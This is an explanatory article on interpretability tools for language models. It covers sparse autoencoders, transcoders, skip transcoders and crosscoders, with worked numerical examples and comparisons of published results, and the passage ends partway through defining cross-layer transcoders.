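# Transcoders and Layer-by-Layer Feature Browsers for Large Language Models

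## What is inside a layer, and how sparse features are extracted from it

A transcoder is a small neural network trained to imitate one part of a large language model in a form that people can inspect. Transcoders are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour through its internal computations. They grew out of a slightly older tool, the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the numbers inside a model as a short list of features, many of which people can recognise. Researchers usually apply both tools one layer at a time, and public websites show the results for several models. Reading these websites requires some knowledge of what a layer contains.

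### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, compares a vector to a longitude and latitude because it gives the position of a point, but in a space with thousands of dimensions instead of two.

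The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can pick up something from "river" earlier in the sentence. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately, without looking at the other tokens. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

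h_mid = h_in + Attention(h_in)

h_out = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

The equations leave out that attention also draws on the vectors of other tokens and that real models rescale the vector before each part. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Each step is an addition, so the vector after layer 12 is the token's starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP parts of layers 1 to 12 have added. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), this sum is what makes it possible to analyse a transformer piece by piece.

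"Layer 12" therefore refers to a location in the model. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the residual stream holds 2,304 numbers per token. The experiments in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) use the residual stream vectors just after layer 12, so a document of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 vectors. Researchers can also take vectors from other points in the same layer, such as just before the MLP or at its output. A vector from any of these points is called an activation vector.

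The MLP itself has a simple form:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ computes weighted sums of the input, usually many more than the residual stream has entries. The layer then applies a nonlinear function σ to each sum. The classic choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each result is the activation of one neuron, and W₂ converts these activations into a vector of the same length as the input.

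### Why single neurons looked hard to read

Neurons are the obvious place to look for meaning because the function σ acts on each one separately. The individual entries of the residual stream have no comparable role in the computation, since rotating the stream's axes and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

Many neurons, however, respond to seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. Barez and colleagues' definition also requires that changing the neuron's activation shifts the model's behaviour on each of the unrelated concepts.

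Most researchers adopted the superposition hypothesis as the explanation. It holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the text, such as "is written in French". A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. If the model gives each feature a direction, some directions must overlap, so measuring along one picks up traces of other features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this interference.

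Sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent from most tokens, makes interference tolerable. Suppose a layer has a single number h to record two features, a and b, which are both zero most of the time and positive otherwise. It can store h = a − b. The positive part of h recovers a whenever b is absent, and the positive part of −h recovers b whenever a is absent. Recovery fails only when both features are present. Shi and colleagues note that as the features become rarer, this kind of ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear readout still misses half the variance of each.

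Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model predicts correctly on A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features, even though the toy model has no superposition. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, disputed the usual interpretation more broadly. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he attributed the apparent opacity of networks largely to bad tools and a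 failure of imagination.

### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation vector really is a sum of a few directions out of a large stock, one can try to learn the stock from many examples. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers had worked on this problem, under the names of sparse coding and dictionary learning, since the 1990s. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tackles it with a network of two steps:

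f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer list f(x), and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list. Each entry of the list belongs to one latent. A latent has a direction it reads, which is its row of W_enc, and a direction it writes, which is its column of W_dec. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (a penalty on active latents)

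The squared error favours an accurate reconstruction, the penalty favours few active latents, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. The training objective does not specify which concepts the SAE should learn. People assign a meaning to a latent after training, based on the texts on which it is active, and it makes sense to call the latent a feature only after that.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic made the case for this method in 2023 on about the smallest language model that has the problem, a one-layer transformer with an MLP of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion vectors of neuron activations, and studied one run with 4,096 latents closely. In that run, separate latents responded to DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The team chose SAEs over stronger dictionary learning algorithms because SAEs can handle very large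 datasets and because their similarity to an MLP makes them less likely to find structure that the model itself cannot use. The team took no position on whether a model is in some deep sense made of such features or whether they are only a convenient description after the fact.

Within a year, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) had trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the residual stream of OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4, as described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

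### A worked example

Take an activation vector with only two entries, x = (2.8, 4.4), and a dictionary of four latents that write in these directions:

- latent 1: (1, 0)
- latent 2: (0, 1)
- latent 3: (0.6, 0.8)
- latent 4: (−0.8, 0.6)

Suppose each latent reads and writes along the same direction, and all biases are zero. The dot products of x with the four directions are 2.8, 4.4, 5.2 and 0.4. With a plain ReLU, all four latents are active, and the decoder returns (5.6, 8.8), exactly twice the right answer, because the latents overlap and their contributions include the same content twice.

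If only latent 3 is active, the decoder returns 5.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16), with a squared error of 0.16. Adding latent 4 at 0.4 makes the copy perfect, as does using latents 1 and 2 without latent 3. With more latents than dimensions, there are many exact ways to write the same vector. They all have zero reconstruction error, so the choice among them depends on the penalty. With a penalty of λ = 1 per active latent, latent 3 alone totals 0.16 + 1 = 1.16 and either exact pair totals 2, so the single latent is preferred. If λ drops to 0.1, the totals are 0.26 and 0.2, and a pair is preferred. The same vector is therefore split into one feature or two depending on λ, even though the model under study has not changed.

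The example also gives values for the quantities that researchers quote for every dictionary. Dictionary width is the number of latents, here 4; *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) maps a dictionary with 16,384. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, which is 1 when only latent 3 is active. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average vector. If the average here were zero, guessing it would give a squared error of 2.8² + 4.4² = 27.2, and the FVU for this one token would be 0.16/27.2, or about 0.006. The FVU is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 when the dictionary does no better than guessing the average.

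A low FVU at a low L0 is only weak evidence that a dictionary explains anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could copy every vector perfectly with one active latent, by holding a latent for every possible direction, and would explain nothing. They also tested how much the remaining reconstruction error harms the model's predictions. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a more lenient measure, which compares the damage with that from setting the activations to zero. The 10% figure is more informative, because setting the residual stream to zero damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

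### Three ways of keeping the list short

The natural penalty is L0 itself, as in the example, but gradient-based training can't minimize a count directly, because a small change in an activation, such as from 2.0 to 1.9, leaves the count the same. Early SAEs therefore combined ReLU with an L1 penalty, the sum of all activations, which falls smoothly as activations fall. This penalty also pushes activations below their true values, an effect called shrinkage. With latent 3 alone active at strength a, and λ = 1, the loss is (5.2 − a)² + 0.16 + a, which is smallest at a = 4.7, half a unit below the true value of 5.2. Designers must also fix the length of each decoder column. Otherwise the SAE can lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making the activations any sparser. The experimenter chooses λ but learns the resulting L0 only after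 training.

TopK, the method of Gao and colleagues, drops the penalty. The encoder computes all its readings, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the example keeps latent 3 at its full 5.2. The experimenter chooses L0 directly, and at equal sparsity Gao and colleagues measured better reconstruction than with ReLU, by a margin that grew with dictionary size. But TopK keeps the same number of latents for every token. Given the faint vector (0.3, 0.4), it would still switch latent 3 on, at 0.5. A variant called Batch TopK fixes the total across a batch of tokens instead, so some tokens can use more latents than others. With TopK, whether a latent is active also depends on the readings of all the others, which makes it awkward to compute a single latent by itself. Partly for this reason, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*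 (2025) replaced TopK with a fixed threshold after training.

JumpReLU includes the threshold from the start. A reading below the threshold becomes zero, and a reading above it passes through unchanged. With a threshold of 4.5, latent 3 keeps its 5.2, the other three latents output zero, and the faint vector (0.3, 0.4) activates nothing. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) learn a threshold for each latent during training and penalise L0 directly. To get round the missing gradient, they use straight-through estimators, which substitute an artificial slope for the jump when training computes its corrections. The experimenter sets the penalty for each active latent, and the number of active latents varies from token to token. On Gemma 2 9B, the method reconstructed activations better than TopK at the same sparsity. Barez and colleagues caution that such gains do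 not reliably make a dictionary more useful in later tasks, and that JumpReLU takes more tuning.

### Dead latents

Under any of these schemes, some latents stop activating. A latent that is never active contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training has no error signal to correct it, and it tends to stay inactive. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens. Without precautions, up to 90% of their latents died. They cut the share to 7% in their largest SAE by starting the encoder as a mirror image of the decoder, as in the worked example, and by adding a second loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Bricken and colleagues had earlier dealt with dead latents by periodically resetting their encoder weights to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. A dictionary can therefore have far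 fewer working latents than its stated width. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

### What is present, and what computed it

Suppose an SAE on the residual stream after layer 12 has a latent for the city of Paris, and this latent is active on some token. Its activation shows that the layer's vector contains something related to Paris, but not where it came from. The residual stream is a running sum, so the MLP of layer 12 may have added the Paris direction, attention may have copied it from an earlier token, or it may have been present since layer 3.

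Moving the SAE to the MLP's output shows which part of the layer wrote the direction, but not what in the input caused the MLP to write it. A second SAE, trained on the MLP's input, would give a list of active input latents to compare with the output latents. But the effect of one input latent on one output latent passes through thousands of neurons and the function σ, so it depends on everything else present on the same token. An SAE is trained only to reconstruct a vector, not to model the step that produced it. A transcoder has the same encoder, decoder and sparse list of latents, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input.

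## How a transcoder replaces one layer's MLP

Researchers first proposed the transcoder under names such as "MLP stretchers" and "predicting future activations". Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) were the first to test it in detail, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They also showed its main use, calculating from the weights alone how strongly a latent in one layer connects to a latent in another.

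### From input to output

For each token, the transcoder starts from x, the residual stream vector after the layer's attention update and after the rescaling that precedes the MLP. The encoder and decoder have the same form as those of an SAE:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Training leaves the language model itself unchanged. Researchers run the model on ordinary text, record the vectors that enter and leave the MLP, and adjust the transcoder to minimise

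‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · (sum of the activations in z)

For an SAE on the MLP's output, with y = MLP(x), the loss is instead

‖y − SAE(y)‖² + λ · (sum of the activations)

An SAE reconstructs its own input, whereas a transcoder has to compute the MLP's output y from its input x. An SAE latent therefore reads and writes in the same space, usually along similar directions. A transcoder latent reads from the MLP's input and writes to its output, so it could read a direction for Paris and write one for France. Anthropic's researchers, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, prefer to call transcoder units "features" because the word conveys this computational role.

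A transcoder has the same formula as an MLP with one hidden layer, but it is wider and has far fewer active units. Dunefsky and colleagues used 32 latents for each entry of the residual stream, so the transcoders for GPT-2 small, which has 768 entries, have 24,576 latents. They trained on 60 million tokens, and each run took between half an hour and three and a half hours on a single GPU. Later transcoders are larger. Those for the Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 latents each.

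In one test, a transcoder found better latents than an SAE, even though predicting y from x is harder than copying y. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. The model's true units are therefore known, and every MLP output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, both with 8,192 latents and eight active, and matched each neuron's writing direction to the most similar latent. The average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also had the lower reconstruction error, 0.010 against 0.038.

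Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. An SAE can reach a low error with any set of directions that adds up to the right vectors. A transcoder's latents must also be predictable from the MLP's input, which rules out many of those sets. The test favours the transcoder in one respect, because the MLP in this model has exactly the form of a TopK transcoder. The transcoder kept its lead when they changed the number of active latents to 4 or 16 or used other sparsity rules, but the MLP was still sparse and the dictionary still had the right number of latents for it. An ordinary MLP does not match a transcoder this closely. Even in this test, recovery was far from complete, since a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

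### Virtual weights

Latent j in the layer 7 transcoder takes the dot product of its reading direction e_j with the vector entering the layer 7 MLP, adds a bias and applies the ReLU. Apart from the rescaling, that vector is the residual stream, which is a running sum of the outputs of earlier components. The dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so each earlier component, such as latent i in the layer 3 transcoder, contributes separately to latent j's dot product.

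The contribution of the layer 3 MLP is e_j · MLP₃(x). If the layer 3 transcoder is a good approximation, its output can stand in for the MLP's. That output is itself a sum over latents, and the part that belongs to latent i is

contribution of i to j = z_i(x) × (d_i · e_j)

where d_i is latent i's writing direction. The first factor, the activation, depends on the prompt. The second contains only trained weights and is the same for every prompt. Researchers call it a virtual weight because it acts as a connection between the two latents, although the model has no single parameter with that value.

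Suppose latent i writes (0, 2, 0) and latent j reads (0.5, 1, 0). The virtual weight is 0 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. Latent i contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3.0 to latent j on a token where its activation is 1.5, and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on a token where its activation is 0.2. The virtual weight is 2 on both tokens.

This contribution is added before latent j's ReLU, so latent j can stay inactive even when the contribution is large. Suppose a third latent writes (−4, 0, 1), which gives it a virtual weight of −2 to latent j, and latent j has a bias of −0.5. If the third latent's activation is 1, latent j's total is 3.0 − 2.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so latent j is active. If the third latent's activation rises to 2, the total is 3.0 − 4.0 − 0.5 = −1.5, so latent j is inactive even though latent i still contributes 3.0.

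The derivation also treats normalisation as fixed. Before each MLP, the model rescales the residual stream by an amount that varies from token to token. Dunefsky and colleagues approximate this step as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate from the vector's length before and after rescaling. If the constant is 0.5, the contribution of 3.0 becomes 1.5. The same constant applies to every contribution to that layer on that token, so their order stays the same.

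A latent can also influence a later latent on a different token, through attention. An attention head decides how much weight A to give each earlier token, and a fixed matrix W_OV determines what it copies from there. The contribution then has three factors:

z_i(x) × A × (e_j · W_OV d_i)

The last factor is again a virtual weight, for the route through this head. If the head leaves the vector in the example unchanged and gives the earlier token a weight of 0.2, the contribution is 1.5 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.6. Because the analysis takes the attention weight A from the actual run of the model, it can trace what the head moved but not why the head attended to that token. Dunefsky and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method.

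### Reading a latent from its weights

Multiplying a latent's reading direction in the same way by the starting vector of each token in the vocabulary gives a score for how strongly that token would activate the latent directly. This calculation requires no text. Dunefsky and colleagues call the resulting list a de-embedding. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the latent probably responds to Eastern European surnames.

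They tested how far such evidence goes in blind case studies, in which they tried to work out what a latent responds to without seeing any text that activates it. In one, they studied latent 355 in the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. They picked a token on which it was strongly active, kept the words hidden, and traced the largest contributions backwards. Latents for semicolons contributed from the token itself. A latent for years such as 1973 and 1971 contributed from one token earlier, one for surnames from two tokens earlier, and one for an opening bracket from six tokens earlier. They guessed that latent 355 responds to semicolons inside citations in brackets. The hidden text was "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

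The test was only partly blind, because first-layer latents tend to respond to single tokens and a list of the active ones nearly reveals the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues recognised this and ran most of their case studies under a stricter rule that also hid the prompt's first-layer activations.

### Why an SAE gives no fixed product across the MLP

Suppose one SAE decomposes the MLP's input and another its output. Let z be the activation of an input latent and z′ that of an output latent. The usual way to estimate the effect of one on the other is to multiply z by the rate at which z′ changes with it:

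z × ∂z′/∂z = z × (∂z′/∂y) × (∂y/∂z)

The term ∂y/∂z describes how the MLP's output responds to the input latent, and it depends on which neurons happen to be active.

An input latent's effect on an MLP neuron can vary between prompts, so no single number describes the strength of the connection. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a is the activation of an input latent for Polish surnames and b is the activation of another input latent. On a prompt where a = 0.5 and b = 0, the neuron is off and a small change in a has no effect, so the strength is 0. If b is 2 instead, the neuron is on and each unit added to a adds one unit to its output, so the strength is 1. In a real MLP, thousands of neurons can switch on or off in this way.

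Researchers can still measure the effect on one prompt, but they can't tell from that measurement whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether Polish surnames would still matter in another sentence. Averaging over many prompts gives a general figure but doesn't show how important the connection is on any particular prompt.

A transcoder moves the MLP's nonlinearity inside its latents. One latent could perform the neuron's whole computation, with activation ReLU(a + b − 1), so that the dependence on b would be part of the input-dependent factor. Once attention and normalisation are fixed, every step from that activation to the next latent's input is linear. Barez and colleagues therefore consider SAEs often sufficient for studying the residual stream, but transcoders essential for studying MLP layers. The benefit depends on how well the transcoder approximates the MLP, and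 even a transcoder that approximates the output well might compute it through different steps than the model does.

### The 2024 comparison with SAEs

A transcoder would be of little use if it were much less accurate or much harder to interpret than an SAE, regardless of its virtual weights. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They replaced one MLP's output with that of a transcoder or an SAE and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. At equal sparsity, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better in all three models, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. But they tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, so better-tuned SAEs might have closed the gap.

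To compare interpretability, the researchers took 50 random latents from a transcoder on layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE of similar sparsity and accuracy. Both read the MLP's input. The researchers mixed the 100 latents and judged whether the texts that most activated each one shared a recognisable pattern before checking which network it came from.

| Judgement | Transcoder | SAE on MLP input |
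|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

A difference of three latents in 50 could easily be chance, and the paper claims only that the two are about equally interpretable. Sixteen of the SAE's 38 interpretable latents seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the transcoder's 41. That leaves 22 SAE latents and 35 transcoder latents with a pattern that involved context, which is a larger difference, though it too comes from one layer of one model.

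### The "greater-than" circuit in GPT-2 small

Given the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found that the MLP of layer 10, counting from 0, plays an important part in this, and they examined its neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues later repeated the analysis with a transcoder, so the neuron-based and transcoder-based descriptions of this MLP can be compared.

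They ran all 100 prompts with starting years from 1700 to 1799 and selected the layer 10 latents whose activations varied most. On these prompts, the selected latents received their strongest inputs from first-layer latents for two-digit numbers, through one attention head in layer 9. They also ranked the first-layer latents by virtual weight, the fixed connection through this head that can be computed without running any prompt, and two-digit numbers were again among the top tokens. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this agreement is unlikely to be accidental.

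They also measured how each latent changes the model's scores for the possible end years. The three latents that varied most each responded to starting years in one range and raised the scores of end years after that range. A few such latents with different ranges can together approximate "greater than", even though none of them compares two numbers.

To see how compact this description is, they kept only the k most variable latents, set the rest to zero, and measured how strongly the model still preferred valid years, then repeated the test with the MLP's neurons. With fewer than 24 units, the latents preserved more of the behaviour than the neurons did. A handful of latents recovered most of it, and reaching the same level took many more neurons. Adding the 24th latent made performance fall sharply. That latent raised the scores of all years about equally, and removing it improved the results.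 Even the complete transcoder did not match the original MLP. The experiment supports the claim that a few latents summarise this computation well, but the 24th latent was removed after the results had been seen, and the task is unusually narrow.

### Skip transcoders

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, repeated the comparison with automatic scoring and more training data. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear path from input to output:

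f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

The researchers trained SAEs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders on Pythia 160M, and SAEs and skip transcoders on Pythia 410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained each dictionary on about 8 billion tokens. All the SAEs reconstructed MLP outputs.

To score a latent, Paulo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 texts that activate it, ranging from weak to strong activation, and had the model write an explanation. A second copy of the model then received the explanation with 50 new texts that activate the latent and 50 that do not. In the detection test, it had to predict which texts activate the latent, and in the fuzzing test, whether the highlighted tokens were the ones that activate it. Guessing would score about 50% on either test. The table gives the detection scores and the percentage increase in the studied model's prediction loss when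 the dictionary's output replaced the MLP's. A dash marks a missing comparison.

| Model | Latents | Active (k) | Detection: SAE | Detection: transcoder | Detection: skip transcoder | Added loss: SAE | Added loss: transcoder | Added loss: skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 32 | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 64 | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
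| Pythia 410M | 65,536 | 32 | 72.7% | – | 83.8% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 71.7% | – | 79.4% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 75.8% | – | 79.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders scored 4 to 14 points higher than SAEs on detection, and also scored higher on fuzzing. Explanations of transcoder latents also stayed more accurate on weak activations, where SAE latents more often respond to something their label doesn't describe.

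This lead is much larger than the one in the 2024 test, perhaps partly because the two tests used different kinds of SAE. Dunefsky and colleagues rated an SAE trained on the MLP's input, while Paulo and colleagues rated SAEs trained on its output. Latents that respond to the MLP's input may be easier to describe from the text than latents that respond to its output. The tests also used different judges and models, so comparing them can't show whether the choice of SAE contributed to the larger lead.

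The plain transcoders had higher added loss than the SAEs, contrary to the 2024 result. Their added loss was even higher at k = 64 than at k = 32, although more active latents should reduce it. The comparison included so few plain transcoders that it is hard to tell whether the architecture or the training was responsible. The skip path removed the disadvantage in both cases, and *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) cites this result as a reason for working mainly with skip transcoders.

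The skip transcoder also had the lowest reconstruction error. In layer 4 of Pythia 160M, the FVU was 0.241 for the SAE, 0.257 for the plain transcoder and 0.126 for the skip transcoder. In layer 10 the values were closer, at 0.135, 0.156 and 0.112. The widest gap was in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, where the FVU was 0.791 for the SAE and 0.183 for the skip transcoder. An SAE that leaves almost 80% of the variance unexplained is a weak baseline, so this comparison probably overstates the skip transcoder's advantage.

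Paulo and colleagues concluded that researchers should move from SAEs on MLP outputs to transcoders, preferably with a skip path. But in their tests, individual transcoder latents were only about as good as SAE latents at picking out properties such as the sentiment or language of a text. Transcoders were also as prone as SAEs to absorption, in which a general latent, such as one for words starting with L, fails to activate on "lion" because a more specific "lion" latent activates instead.

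### What the skip path absorbs

An MLP is nonlinear as a whole, but part of what it does may be close to a single linear map that applies to every token. A plain transcoder has to spend latents on that part. Consider an MLP with two inputs and two outputs:

MLP(x₁, x₂) = (0.5x₁, 0.5x₂) + (0, 2 · ReLU(x₁ − 3))

For the input (4, −1), the output is (2, −0.5) + (0, 2) = (2, 1.5). A plain transcoder can produce this with three active latents: one for positive x₁, one for negative x₂, and one for the threshold at 3. A skip transcoder whose W_skip multiplies by 0.5 produces (2, −0.5) through the linear path and needs only the threshold latent. Its latents can then be used for the part of the computation that changes with the input.

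The problem grows with the size of the vectors. As long as the same k latents stay active, a transcoder's output can vary in at most k directions, which for k = 32 in Gemma 2 2B means 32 out of 2,304. An MLP is also linear while its set of active neurons stays the same, but its output can usually vary in far more directions. The skip path doesn't have this limit because W_skip can act on all 2,304 directions at once.

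### What it may hide

The same property makes the skip path hard to inspect. In the two-dimensional example, the input (1, −1) activates no latents in the skip transcoder, yet the MLP's output is (0.5, −0.5). Someone who looked only at the latents would conclude that the layer had done nothing. For Gemma 2 2B, W_skip is a matrix of about 5.3 million numbers, all used on every token, and it isn't divided into concepts that could be labeled.

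The finding that the skip path does not reduce interpretability calls for some caution, because the scores cover only the latents and miss whatever moves from them into the linear path. Paulo and colleagues leave the analysis of W_skip to future work and suggest splitting it into its main directions or comparing it with a linear approximation calculated directly from the MLP.

The skip path also changes virtual weights, because a latent's output can now pass through the skip path of a layer in between before it reaches a later latent. In the earlier example, latent i writes (0, 2, 0). If the skip path of layer 5 multiplies vectors by 0.5, it adds (0, 1, 0) to the residual stream. Latent j in layer 7 reads both, so the total virtual weight rises from 2 to 3. At an activation of 1.5, the contribution is 4.5 instead of 3.0. With normalisation fixed, the connection is still an activation multiplied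 by a factor made of weights, but that factor is no longer just the dot product of latent i's decoder vector and latent j's encoder vector. Paulo and colleagues expected skip transcoders to work well for tracing circuits, but did not test this.

A skip path can lower FVU without bringing the model's predictions any closer to the original model's. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* when they added one to a sparse MLP replacement built from the model's own neurons.

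A single linear map also cannot help where the MLP applies different maps to different inputs. Anthropic's researchers raised this problem in the Transformer Circuits Thread, using addition as an example. A transcoder can represent addition as a lookup table with separate latents for separate cases, but this misses the geometric structure models seem to use for numbers. The researchers estimated that capturing all of a model's computation this way would take an "astronomical number of features". They proposed instead replacing the MLP with a collection of linear maps, only a few of which are active at a time.

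Skip transcoders have nonetheless become a standard option. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes transcoders with and without the skip path for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At the same L0, the skip path lowered the FVU. On a sample prompt in the 1B model, it also reduced the number of latents needed to account for a given share of the influence on the output. McDougall and colleagues also include the skip path because a model may spread one feature over several layers, and a single-layer transcoder would otherwise need latents just to carry that feature forward.

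## Transcoders and crosscoders that span several layers

A skip path lets a single-layer transcoder pass a feature along without using latents for it, but each layer still has its own dictionary, trained without reference to the others. Many features last for more than one layer, because a direction that one layer writes to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. An SAE at every layer in between has to learn that direction again.

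*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note from Anthropic, describes a hypothetical model in which features 1 and 2 are present from layer L onwards. The MLPs of layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into feature 3, and all three are still in the residual stream at layer L+4. Separate SAEs on layers L to L+4 would learn features 1 and 2 five times each and feature 3 three times, giving 13 latents for three features. In a causal diagram of these latents, most of the arrows would connect a feature to its own copy in the next layer.

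Transcoders don't have to reproduce information that just stays in the residual stream, but they do repeat a feature when successive MLPs amplify it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found a seven-step chain of latents in a set of single-layer transcoders, all of them representing Copenhagen.

### Features built by several layers

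Several layers may also build one feature together. Each MLP adds its output to the same residual stream, so two neighbouring MLPs can act almost like halves of one wider MLP, except that the second can also read the first one's output. If a computation needs fewer steps than the model has layers, the model can spread a single step over two layers. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition.

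Suppose a model adds the vector (0, 2), which points in its direction for France, to the residual stream whenever the direction for Paris is present at strength 1. The MLP in layer 5 might add (0, 1.2) and the MLP in layer 6 the remaining (0, 0.8). Separate transcoders would learn one latent in each layer, and neither latent would show the full effect.

The evidence that several layers jointly construct a feature is weaker than the evidence that features repeat across layers. Lindsey and colleagues observed that many features grow gradually over several layers, as the joint-construction hypothesis predicts, but they point out that one layer could also produce a feature by itself and the next could amplify it. Shi and colleagues also distinguish persistence from joint construction. They found no published limit on how many features a group of layers could store jointly, although such limits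 exist for single layers.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on the activations of several layers at once. With a_l for the residual stream vector at layer l, it computes one list of latents for all the layers and rebuilds each layer from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc,1 a_1 + … + W_enc,L a_L + b_enc)

â_l = W_dec,l f + b_dec,l

Each latent has separate reading and writing directions at every layer. The loss is the sum of the squared errors at all layers plus a penalty for each latent, proportional to its activation times the summed lengths of its writing directions. The penalty is therefore larger for a latent that writes strongly to ten layers than for one that writes equally strongly to two.

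Lindsey and colleagues call this basic form acausal, because a latent can use the vector at layer 18 to reconstruct the vector at layer 1, which the model computed first. In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads from one assigned layer and reconstructs only that layer and later ones. This makes it better suited to studying circuits, but it needed three to four times as many latents to perform as well as the acausal version.

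A crosscoder treats a feature as the same at two layers if it is active on the same tokens, even if its direction has changed. In an 18-layer model, the writing directions of most latents drifted substantially, even across layers where the latent wrote strongly, though they were far more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict.

The researchers compared an acausal crosscoder on this model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which means that the layers share a good deal of structure. It also used far fewer active latents to describe the whole model at a given accuracy. But each crosscoder latent reads and writes at all 18 layers, so training takes about 18 times as much computation per latent. In large training runs, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Limiting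 each latent to a window of neighbouring layers did not improve this trade-off, because performance changed steadily with the width of the window and no width gave most of the benefit for little computation.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) applies the same idea to the MLPs. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With x_l for the input to the MLP at layer l and y_l for its output, Ameisen and colleagues define

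z_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l x_l)

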